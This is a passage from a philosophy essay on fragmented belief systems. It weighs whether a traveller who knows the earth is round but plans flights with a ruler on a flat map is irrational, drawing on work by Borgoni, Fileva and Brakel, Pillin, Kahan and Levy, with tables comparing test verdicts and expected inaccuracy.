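Jenkin names *Rationality in Fragmented Belief Systems* (Borgoni, 2021) as a defence of a view like Austerity. Borgoni's earlier paper, *Dissonance and Doxastic Resistance* (2015), helps explain why someone might be so strict. Sometimes a person examines one of her beliefs, judges it false, and finds that she still has it. Borgoni calls this critical doxastic resistance ("doxastic" means concerning belief) and considers it a distinct kind of irrationality. It breaks a norm of critical reasoning that a person's evaluation of her beliefs should automatically take effect in those beliefs.

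The norm is plausible because judging one's own beliefs differs from judging other people's. If the traveller decides that a friend's belief is false, she still has to persuade the friend, but deciding that her own belief is false should be enough for her to drop it. Someone who judges her own belief false and can't drop it relates to it almost as if it were the friend's. The strict view can therefore answer the argument from inability by saying that this inability is the fault Borgoni describes, so it can hardly also be the excuse.

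A person with this fault can still be honest about it. Borgoni's *Dissonance and Moorean Propositions* (2015) concerns people who sincerely assert one thing while their automatic behaviour suggests they believe the opposite. Such a person might say, "The earth is round, but I believe it is flat." Philosophers call sentences like this Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who noticed that they sound absurd but could be true. Borgoni thinks the person can be justified in asserting such a sentence, because it correctly reports her state of mind, but that she is irrational to be in that state.

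All this assumes that the person has two beliefs. Schwitzgebel would describe her as in between believing and not believing. In *Dissonance and Irrationality*, Borgoni replies that this description leaves out the conflict she experiences, and that in some cases she does have two contradictory beliefs.

The traveller doesn't clearly break Borgoni's norm. When she sees the string, she judges that her line isn't the shortest route and stops believing that it is. Someone who broke the norm would agree that the ruler line is longer than the string and go on believing that it is the shortest. The relapse is harder to classify. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, the traveller may have corrected only one of several copies of her belief about rulers. In that case, she breaks the norm if it applies to every copy of a belief she has judged false, but not if it applies only to the copy she was using.

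### Making the best of a belief that won't move

If a person couldn't change one belief, she might have to choose between being inconsistent and making a further mistake. In *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, Daoust imagines Anna, who knows that some claim has an objective probability of 0.6. Her credence in it should be 0.6, but she can't lower it below 0.8. What should her credence be that the claim is false?

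To be consistent with the laws of probability, Anna would need a credence of 0.2, so that her two credences add up to 1. But she knows that the claim has a 0.4 chance of being false. Daoust compares her options using the Brier score, which counts a claim as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and squares the distance between that number and the credence. A lower score means greater accuracy.

| | Credence that it is true | Credence that it is false | Expected inaccuracy |
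|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| One credence stuck, the other accurate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| One credence stuck, the other adjusted to match | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

Anna does best to keep the accurate credence of 0.4, even though her credences then add up to 1.2. Daoust concludes that people with faults like Anna's shouldn't always follow Alex Worsnip's recommendation to treat inconsistency as off-limits when they work out what to believe.

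Likewise, a person who can't stop believing that the earth is flat shouldn't give up her belief that it is round to make the two agree. Her inability therefore justifies keeping a good belief alongside a bad one, but it doesn't justify the bad one. Daoust still counts Anna's 0.8 as a failure to respond to what she knows, and the combination of 0.8 and 0.4 as inconsistent, even though it is the best she can manage.

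### Fear on a bridge that is known to be safe

Fileva and Brakel think that some people who keep a belief against their own evidence aren't irrational. One of their examples is Luke, who knows the Grand Canyon Skywalk is safe but can't bring himself to cross it. He could say, "It is safe, but I don't believe it is." Their second example is from Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Kolya, a schoolboy, lies between the rails to impress his friends and lets a train pass over him. He faints, even though he has measured the gap and knows the train can't touch him.

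Fileva and Brakel explain these cases with the theory that people have two kinds of thinking. "System I" is automatic and works by association, while "System II" is reflective. Luke's fear comes from System I, and his judgement that the walkway is safe comes from System II. Fileva and Brakel hold that System I processes, like reflexes, are neither rational nor irrational. A "hyper-rational" person might feel exactly as much fear as the evidence supported, but nobody has to be hyper-rational. They suspect that someone who felt no fear on the Skywalk would have something wrong with their brain.

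A belief can be irrational even if the process behind it is neither rational nor irrational. The fall of a coin is neither, but a juror who believed that a defendant was guilty because a coin landed heads would be irrational. Fileva and Brakel recognise this and add that when the evidence from System I is extremely compelling, a person isn't irrational if she fails to form the opposite belief based on System II alone.

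"Compelling" evidence could mean good evidence or evidence that is hard to resist. The sight of the drop is very hard to resist, but it is poor evidence about the strength of the glass, as Luke would admit. If the claim is only that nobody could be expected to resist it, Fileva and Brakel are relying on the argument from inability again, with "can't" now meaning that a normal person can't. Jenkin's example of group prejudice is a problem for this version, because a normal person may have that prejudice too.

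Fileva and Brakel's own exceptions confirm that a belief's automatic origin isn't enough to excuse the believer. A man with anorexia may agree that he is far too thin and still believe that he is fat. An automatic process gives him that impression, and he finds it overwhelming, but they call his belief irrational for three reasons: the process is working abnormally, he treats its result as if it were a conclusion from evidence, and he acts on it despite strong evidence that doing so will harm him. Luke, by contrast, lets his children cross the Skywalk, and he loses little by staying behind.

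The traveller does rather badly by these conditions. Drawing a straight line on a map is normal, but she treats the result as a fact about the world and acts on it even though the cost of the fuel gives her a good reason not to. She would also break Fileva and Brakel's rule that claims about the world have to rest on evidence others can share, because she tells people that the flight passes over New York. Under the same rule, Luke may say that the Skywalk is safe and that he doesn't believe it, but he may not tell people that it is unsafe. Their defence suits someone who briefly feels that Australians must be about to fall off the globe but still books a flight to Sydney.

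### Whose beliefs have to agree?

Jenkin and Borgoni both hold a person to standards that apply across her compartments. Bendaña (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, argues that norms of rationality can't both apply across compartments and be impersonal, that is, apply without regard to who the thinker is.

If one woman believes that the ruler line is the shortest route and her sister believes that it isn't, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. A rule against inconsistency therefore has to specify which beliefs must agree. It could cover beliefs used together in one compartment, whoever holds them. That rule is impersonal, but it allows conflicts between two compartments just as it allows them between two sisters. Or the rule could cover all of one person's beliefs. It would then apply across compartments, but it would depend on whose beliefs they are.

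Bendaña points out that if no norms apply across compartments, it can't be irrational for a person's compartments to conflict, however badly they conflict and however powerful her mind is. This would help the traveller much more than the argument from inability does, because leaving the conflict in place wouldn't be irrational even if she could remove it in a second. Jenkin's requirement would not apply either, because it requires her to use at the wall map a reason that she has been using elsewhere.

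Pillin tries to relax the usual norms without going so far. By the usual standard every human being is irrational, so Pillin wants one that real people can meet, but not a theory that turns mistakes into rational beliefs. On this view, the ordinary norms hold within each compartment but not between compartments. But Pillin's precautionary norms about dividing one's thinking seem to reintroduce a standard for the person as a whole, so Bendaña's dilemma would apply to those norms too.

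Bendaña finds some norms that apply across compartments compelling, but thinks either choice has drawbacks. We seem to lose less by giving up the idea that the norms are impersonal. The traveller's relation to her own beliefs differs from her relation to her sister's. She pays for the fuel whichever compartment she used to plan the flight, and she can fetch the globe. If norms may depend on whose beliefs they govern, they may also depend on what that person can do, as they do on Jenkin's scale.

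### Irrational but not to blame

Being unable to remove the intuition is a more convincing defence against blame than against a charge of irrationality. If a driver has a first, unforeseeable seizure and hits a parked car, we don't blame him, but we don't conclude that he drove well. Similarly, a person may have an irrational belief without being at fault for it.

Some philosophers connect blame and irrationality more closely. Bergman, in *Internalism and Culpable Irrationality*, uses "culpabilism" for the view that people are to blame for at least some of their violations of rational requirements. Some have argued from this view that a person must always be able to tell, from her own perspective, whether she is meeting the requirements, since it would be unfair to blame her otherwise. The argument from inability also draws a conclusion about what rationality requires from what we can fairly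 blame people for. But if people are to blame for only some violations, there can be others they couldn't have avoided, and these would still be violations.

By Jenkin's standard, someone who has never connected the shape of the earth with her wall map has an irrational belief about the ruler line, but it would be odd to blame her for it. Nor should anyone blame the retired man for spending his weeks on something else. The traveller who has twice paid for the extra fuel may still be unable to make herself think of the globe when she picks up the ruler. But she can pin a note to the map beforehand, and she is to blame if she doesn't.

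## What separates this from self-deception, delusion and ordinary inconsistency?

Katie believes that her wife is faithful despite strong evidence of an affair. Like the traveller, she has a belief that her own evidence counts against, and on some accounts both women also hold the better-supported belief in another compartment of the mind. But the traveller would probably welcome a note on her map, while Katie would not welcome a note telling her to read her wife's messages. To distinguish the traveller's case, we need tests that apply to both women and to other people whose minds seem divided.

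### Five tests

The evidence test is whether the person believes, in at least one compartment, what her evidence supports. Egan thinks it is better for such a belief to be available for more purposes, but warns that we can't measure this by counting compartments. A traveller who uses her knowledge of the globe only in pub quizzes might have it in a single compartment, and so might a traveller who uses it for every flight.

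A stricter version would require every compartment to respond to the evidence. Cristina Borgoni proposes something like this. On her view, the beliefs a person isn't using at the moment count as evidence, and the beliefs she is using ought to be sensitive to them. Pillin objects that if "sensitive" means the two sets mustn't contradict each other, this is just the consistency requirement again, and if it means something weaker, Borgoni hasn't explained what. On a possible middle reading, an unused belief counts against a contrary one but needn't always outweigh it, much as one witness's testimony counts against another's. But the traveller would fail even this version at the wall map, where her knowledge of the globe should easily outweigh her trust in the ruler.

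The question test is simpler. We ask the person outright and see whether she answers accurately. All the students Carbon asked about the shape of the world would pass.

A person passes the task test if each of her beliefs is active in the tasks it suits. Egan's driver passes if she uses her beliefs about Baltimore in Baltimore and her beliefs about New Brunswick in New Brunswick. Another driver could have the same beliefs, divided in the same way, and be lost in both cities because she uses each set in the wrong city.

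The motive test is whether a wish not to know keeps the beliefs apart. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, describes a feature of self-deception that makes the test easier to apply. A man who deceives himself about his wife's affair ignores evidence that would persuade him if he heard the same case with the names removed. Katie, similarly, might tell a friend in her position that the partner was obviously having an affair. The traveller would make the same mistake about a stranger's journey as about her own, because she would draw the same straight line for both.

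Finally, we can ask whether the person changes course when the false belief leads her to make a mistake. This correction test is harder to pass than the question test, because people can admit a mistake and keep making it.

### An astronomer and a doctor

Some people with inconsistent beliefs seem to function very well. One is Geach's Japanese astronomer, who treated the sun as a god and also studied it. He easily passes the task test because he keeps his worship separate from his research.

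His beliefs may not conflict, though. He may think that the sun is a god whose body is a ball of hot gas, and so be able to study the body without denying the god. His beliefs are inconsistent only if he also thinks that a natural body can't be divine, or if his religion makes claims about the sun that his measurements contradict. Geach's example, as Evnine and Lengbeyer relay it, doesn't include these details.

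The legal scholar Dan Kahan has a clearer case, a Pakistani doctor who says he disbelieves in evolution "at home" and believes in it "at work". Kahan took the case from *Muslims and evolution* (Everhart and Hameed 2013), a study that interviewed 23 Pakistani-American doctors at a convention in the United States. Fourteen accepted evolution, three rejected it and six held other views, so a doctor as divided as Kahan's was probably unusual even in that group. But Salman Hameed described a similar Turkish doctor in a later talk on Muslim doctors, covered by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That doctor said, "I accept evolution scientifically, but reject it religiously".

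Kahan denies that such people contradict themselves. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cognitive dualism and beliefs as “dispositions to action” … a fragment*, he argues that a belief exists only together with the emotions, desires and judgements that accompany it and what a person does with them. On this view, the doctor believes in evolution as part of practising medicine and disbelieves in it as part of belonging to a religious community, and he would contradict himself only if the two activities interfered with each other. When interviewers ask people like him about the contradiction, they stare blankly, shrug, or explain that the evolution they reject at home and the evolution they accept at work are "entirely different things".

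Kahan's main example is an astrophysicist who thinks at work that the laws of nature determine everything. At home she is proud of her children for working hard, and furious with a friend's unfaithful husband. This example is weaker than the doctor's, because many philosophers think that people can deserve praise and blame even if the laws of nature determine what they do. If they are right, the astrophysicist isn't being inconsistent. The doctor is harder to defend this way, because human beings either descended from earlier species or didn't.

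Kahan's account of belief also seems to rule out some real disagreements. If beliefs contradict each other only when the activities they support interfere, then two people who use their beliefs for different activities don't disagree. But a biologist who teaches that humans evolved and a preacher who denies it do disagree, even if neither ever interferes with the other's work. So the doctor's excuse can't be that his two beliefs are about different things.

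He may instead understand the theory and reason from it at work without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Kahan mentions research in which religious students who rejected evolution learned it as readily as students who believed in it, which shows that understanding doesn't require belief. Or he may believe the theory, and his denial at home may be more like a declaration of loyalty. Kahan himself did not treat the psychology as settled. In 2014 he wrote for the Cultural Cognition Project that he was still trying to identify and test the mechanisms that could produce belief and disbelief side by side.

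The doctor's activities could also start to interfere with each other. Suppose he joins a school board that has to choose a biology textbook. He is there both as a doctor and as a member of his community, and he has to vote one way or the other. Kahan would presumably have to say that the doctor's beliefs contradict each other from then on, even though his beliefs about evolution haven't changed.

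### Resisting one's own evidence

Katie is different because she has reason to avoid finding out. Philosophers disagree about whether she also believes that her wife is unfaithful. On an account like Davidson's, which Levy calls influential, she believes both that her wife is faithful and that she isn't, and keeps the two beliefs in separate compartments. That would explain why she says her wife is faithful but leaves the room whenever her wife's phone lights up. Others think that what she says about her wife is an avowal or a pretence, not a belief. Levy also describes a distinction between self-deception and self-delusion. If Katie happily read out her wife's messages to friends, some philosophers would call her self-deluded, because nothing in her behaviour would suggest that she knew better.

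Avoiding the phone doesn't prove that she has a second belief, because she may only suspect an affair. A credence of 0.3 would be enough to make someone leave a phone alone. This makes the evidence test hard to apply to her. She passes it only if she has a hidden belief in the affair, but she is treating her evidence badly either way.

Jack, who believes that NASA is hiding the flatness of the earth, seems at first sight a simpler case. His mind isn't divided about the earth, so there is no compartment in which he responds to the evidence. Levy points out that a strange belief can be reasonable if it comes from people one has grounds to treat as authorities. This may help some religious believers, who get their beliefs from sources they regard as authoritative, much as most of us get our beliefs about physics. It does little to help Jack, because the consensus against him is about as broad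 as a consensus can be and anybody who looks can find the evidence.

Real flat-earthers may be less like Jack than they sound. Sebastian Dieguez, whom Levy discusses, thinks almost all of them are fans of the view rather than believers in it. Levy calls the state they may be in a "shmelief", which begins when someone playfully imagines that the world is a certain way, becomes absorbed in the idea and mistakes it for a belief. A flat-earther of this kind would say the earth is flat but rely on its being round whenever he books a flight. This reverses the case of the traveller, who says the earth is round but relies on a flat one when she uses a ruler. Other people who report such beliefs are joking or taking sides. Levy thinks shmeliefs are rarer than Dieguez supposes, partly because insincere answers are so common.

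The psychiatric patients in *Just Another Article on Moore’s Paradox, but We Don’t Believe That* know the truth and can state it. Chris, who has anorexia, admits that he is too thin but keeps eating too little. Jill, who has a phobia of spiders, cringes at a Huntsman spider in her basement even though she accepts that it is harmless. Fileva and Brakel divide people with Jill's phobia into two groups. The first group recognise that their fear is a faulty automatic association and keep it separate from their considered view of the spider. The second group discount what they know and believe that every spider is dangerous. Fileva and Brakel call only the second group irrational.

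By this standard, a phobic person who understands her fear does better than the traveller, who trusts her ruler line, even though only the fear is abnormal.

### How the cases come out

In the table, "pass" under "Motive" means that the person does not keep the beliefs apart out of a wish not to know. The person who wrongly denied that whales have hair is the example of ordinary inconsistency.

| Case | Evidence | Question | Task | Motive | Correction |
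|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller | Pass | Pass on the earth's shape, fail on the route | Fail on long routes | Pass | Pass, but relapses |
| Whales without hair | Pass | Fail until reminded | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Geach's astronomer | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | No known error |
| Kahan's doctor | Pass | Pass at work, fail at home | Pass | Unclear | No known error |
| Katie | Pass only if she has two beliefs | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
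| Jack | Fail | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Fail |
| Chris | Pass | Pass in words | Fail | Unclear | Fail |

The traveller most resembles the person who was wrong about whales. Both have the knowledge they need, neither has a motive to ignore it, and both correct the mistake when someone points it out. The only known difference is that the traveller later repeats her mistake.

The evidence test is very easy to pass. Chris passes, though his belief may kill him. So would O'Brien's citizens of Gullible, who believe whatever anyone tells them and therefore believe many truths. Egan uses the test only to compare divided people with people who have no accurate belief, and it is reasonable for that purpose. Jack would be better informed if he believed, in one compartment of his mind, that the earth is round, but that alone wouldn't make him rational.

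It isn't always clear what counts as responding to the evidence, either. Sullivan-Bissett raises the possibility that some delusions and some cases of self-deception are appropriate responses to evidence. Suppose a man with a brain injury finds that his wife suddenly feels like a stranger to him, though she looks exactly as she always did. The idea that an impostor has replaced her would explain his experience, but it is a bad explanation, because everyone he knows tells him she is his wife. If he believes it anyway, he is weighing his evidence badly rather than ignoring it.

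The result of the question test depends heavily on the question and the setting. The traveller gives the right answer if someone asks her what shape the earth is, but not if someone asks her for the shortest way to Los Angeles. The doctor would give one answer in the clinic and another at home. People also don't always say what they believe. Levy describes an experiment in which Schaffner and Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Among people who said they had voted for Trump, 15 per cent chose the photograph of his inauguration, although the crowd in it was plainly smaller. They would fail the question test, but most of them surely believed, correctly, that Obama's crowd was larger.

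The motive test picks out Katie but misses everyone whose beliefs are divided without a motive, including Lewis with his two pictures of Princeton. It might also pick out people who are doing nothing wrong. A woman whose father died of an inherited disease may decide not to take the test that would tell her whether she will get it. She doesn't want to know, but she believes nothing against her evidence, and she can give the risk as one half if that is what it is. Katie goes wrong because she already has evidence and won't let it affect what she believes. The doctor is hard to classify because he knows a good deal about evolution and doesn't avoid the subject, but he may well be reluctant to bring what he knows into his religious life, where it could lose him friends.

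The correction test is only informative when a mistake can be detected. The traveller fails to find the shortest route, and a string on a globe proves it. Nothing that happens at a shrine is likely to prove that the sun isn't a god, so we don't learn how the astronomer would respond to a correction. It would be fairer to ask what people would do if they saw clear evidence of a mistake. This is much harder to answer for the astronomer than for the traveller, because it isn't clear what the evidence would be.

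### Can the evidence support both sides?

In all these cases except perhaps the astronomer's and the doctor's, the person's evidence clearly favours one side. Pillin is interested in people whose evidence seems to support both sides equally well. Her example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which she treats as a single believer. As she reads its 2023 report, the panel asserts that global warming will exceed 2 °C during this century, and also that it won't. A different climate model supports each claim. The models are equally reliable and start from the same record of past emissions, but rest on different assumptions about what comes next.

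The usual advice to someone with inconsistent beliefs is to drop one or suspend judgement on both. Pillin thinks both options are bad here. The panel has no reason to drop one claim rather than the other. If it had to suspend judgement on both, she argues, scientists who study complex systems could hardly ever believe anything, because a reliable model and relevant evidence are the best support they can expect to have. She concludes that justification itself comes in compartments, so the same evidence can justify a claim in one compartment and its denial in another.

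To make this precise, she uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each compartment has a ranking of the worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed, and the ranking reflects the assumptions the person makes in that compartment. Evidence E justifies a claim in a compartment if, among the worlds where E is true, the claim is true in all the most plausible ones. In the climate example, E is the record of emissions so far.

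| | Compartment that assumes high emissions | Compartment that assumes low emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Most plausible world in which E is true | Warming continues and exceeds 2 °C | Warming continues but does not exceed 2 °C |
| "Warming will continue" | Justified | Justified |
| "Warming will exceed 2 °C" | Justified | Not justified |
| "Warming will not exceed 2 °C" | Not justified | Justified |

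Since premises from different compartments can't be combined, nothing ever justifies the claim that warming both will and won't exceed 2 °C.

An obvious objection is that the panel doesn't contradict itself. It says what will happen if emissions are high and what will happen if they are very low, just as a doctor may say that a patient will recover if she takes her tablets and won't if she doesn't. Pillin replies that the panel doesn't, strictly speaking, assert claims of the form "if this model is right, then …". She adds that it is hard to see how anyone could believe a model, since it is a piece of computer code. But the panel can believe a conditional claim about emissions without believing any code. The passages Pillin quotes from the report name the emissions scenario after each prediction, which suggests that the panel meant the predictions to be conditional.

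Pillin also has a better example. Two groups of scientists could both model a future with low emissions, build their models differently because nobody knows the best way to do it, and get opposite results, with one model predicting more than 2 °C of warming and the other less. Adding an "if" to each prediction would not remove this conflict. But the predictions can't both be true, so a scientist who trusts both models equally can't be more than 50 per cent confident of either on all her evidence. She can keep everything she has learned by believing that each model makes its prediction, and it is hard to see what she would gain by also believing both predictions. Pillin's account seems more convincing if the scientist merely accepts each prediction while she works with the model that produced it.

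Even if Pillin is right about the scientists, her account doesn't cover every inconsistency, and she doesn't intend it to. She proposes two precautionary norms.

1. Divide your thinking only when you have equally good justification for claims that conflict, and neither dropping one of them nor suspending judgement would do justice to it.
2. Divide it no further than the situation requires.

The second norm is there because each new compartment isolates some of what a person knows from the rest and gives her another set of assumptions to keep track of. Pillin also suggests limiting how far the rankings in different compartments may differ, though she thinks the right limit will vary from case to case.

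Pillin's example of ordinary inconsistency is a student who believes both that her philosophy seminar is on Tuesday and that it isn't. The student can't have good justification for both beliefs, so she should recheck her reasons and give up the belief that lacks support. Pillin grants that this case also involves some uncertainty, but uncertainty alone doesn't entitle anyone to divide their thinking.

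The traveller is like this student. Her belief in the ruler conflicts with her knowledge of the globe, and the evidence isn't evenly balanced, so she breaks the first norm if she keeps both, however convenient that is. The doctor might do better, because Pillin counts having two equally reliable sources as a reason to divide. But he would have to consider his religious authorities as reliable as biologists about the history of life, which is hard to reconcile with relying on the biologists when a patient's health is at stake.

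Pillin thinks a person can keep her thinking divided until a decision depends on the conflict. The author in the preface paradox may never face such a decision, but a government that reads the climate panel's report does. The government could use only the claim that both compartments share, that warming will continue, but that is too vague to plan with. A majority vote can't settle the matter, because there are only two compartments and they disagree. Pillin instead compares the consequences of each possible error. If a government prepares for less than 2 °C of warming and gets more, the consequences are far worse than if it prepares for more and gets less. So the scientists should tell it that warming will exceed 2 °C. She doubts that this prediction should be called a belief, because the scientists have chosen it for its consequences as well as its truth.

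Egan describes a more familiar way to resolve a conflict between two beliefs, which is to compare the grounds for each and drop the one with less support. This is the right method for the traveller. She can see from the string which route is shorter, so she doesn't have to ask which mistake would waste more fuel. Pillin's method is for people who have looked at the evidence and found it inconclusive.

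### Harm or irrationality?

Pillin openly considers how bad an error would be when deciding what to accept. The tests may also depend, less obviously, on how bad errors would be. If so, they may measure how much harm a divided mind does rather than how irrational it is.

The task test is the most open to objection. The retired man in Berlin has the same false belief about rulers as the traveller, and the same evidence against it. He passes the test because he only uses a ruler on town plans, while she fails because she also plans flights. But if rationality depends on how a person's beliefs relate to their evidence, the two should be equally rational. Egan acknowledges that it isn't clear whether using the wrong beliefs for a task is a failure of rationality or of some other kind. In a footnote, he credits Carolina Flores with the point that practical and epistemic standards can conflict.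 For example, a philosophy student may have strong evidence for a sceptical conclusion, yet it may be better for her, at least practically, if that conclusion guides very little of what she does.

Fileva and Brakel consider practical consequences when they judge whether someone is irrational. They excuse Luke for staying off the Skywalk because he has no strong reason to cross, but they don't excuse Chris, because undereating will harm him. They say Chris would no longer be irrational if he acted on the evidence and tried to gain weight, even if he still couldn't believe he was thin. They conclude that responding properly to evidence has a "pragmatic element".

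Fileva and Brakel's standard has a strange result. Suppose Luke's daughter falls ill in the middle of the walkway and he still can't make himself go to her. He now has a very strong reason to cross, so by their standard he has become irrational. But his fear and his evidence about the glass are the same as they were a minute earlier. It seems more accurate to say that his belief about the walkway is as rational or irrational as it was before, but that it has started to do harm.

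Fileva and Brakel could answer that a person's actions show how he regards his impression. Chris starves himself, so he treats his feeling of being fat as a fact about his body, whereas eating properly would be a sign that he treated it as a symptom. This is a good answer about Chris, and it does not depend on harm, since he would be making the same mistake about his body if undereating were harmless. But it does not explain the difference between Luke before and after his daughter fell ill, because he gives in to his fear both times.

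A division between beliefs can also be irrational even when it helps the person who has it. Suppose that the affair is long over, that Katie's wife will never have another, and that the truth would only make Katie miserable. Her division now does her more good than harm, but she still fails the motive test, and she would still see what the evidence meant if it were about somebody else. The motive and evidence tests therefore measure something other than harm. So does the correction test, if we ask what people would do when they saw that they were wrong, however much harm the mistake had done them.

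The task test can be repaired in a similar way. We can ask whether the person uses what she knows when it bears on a question she is trying to answer, however little the answer matters, rather than whether her beliefs serve her well in each task. A driver in Baltimore still needn't think about New Brunswick, because it doesn't affect which way to turn. The retired man passes as long as he asks only about routes across Berlin. If his granddaughter wants to know the shortest way to Los Angeles for her homework and he uses the ruler, he fails just as the traveller does, though the only harm is a wrong homework answer.

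This repaired test comes close to Jenkin's requirement that beliefs respond to all the relevant reasons a person has, and it changes two of the verdicts in the table. A smooth home and work life is no longer enough for the doctor to pass. When he sincerely asks at home where human beings came from, he fails if he leaves out what he knows from work, because it bears on the answer. He passes only if he isn't asking that question at home and is instead taking part in a way of life in which people say certain things about it. The astronomer's verdict depends on whether any of his measurements bear on whether the sun is a god.
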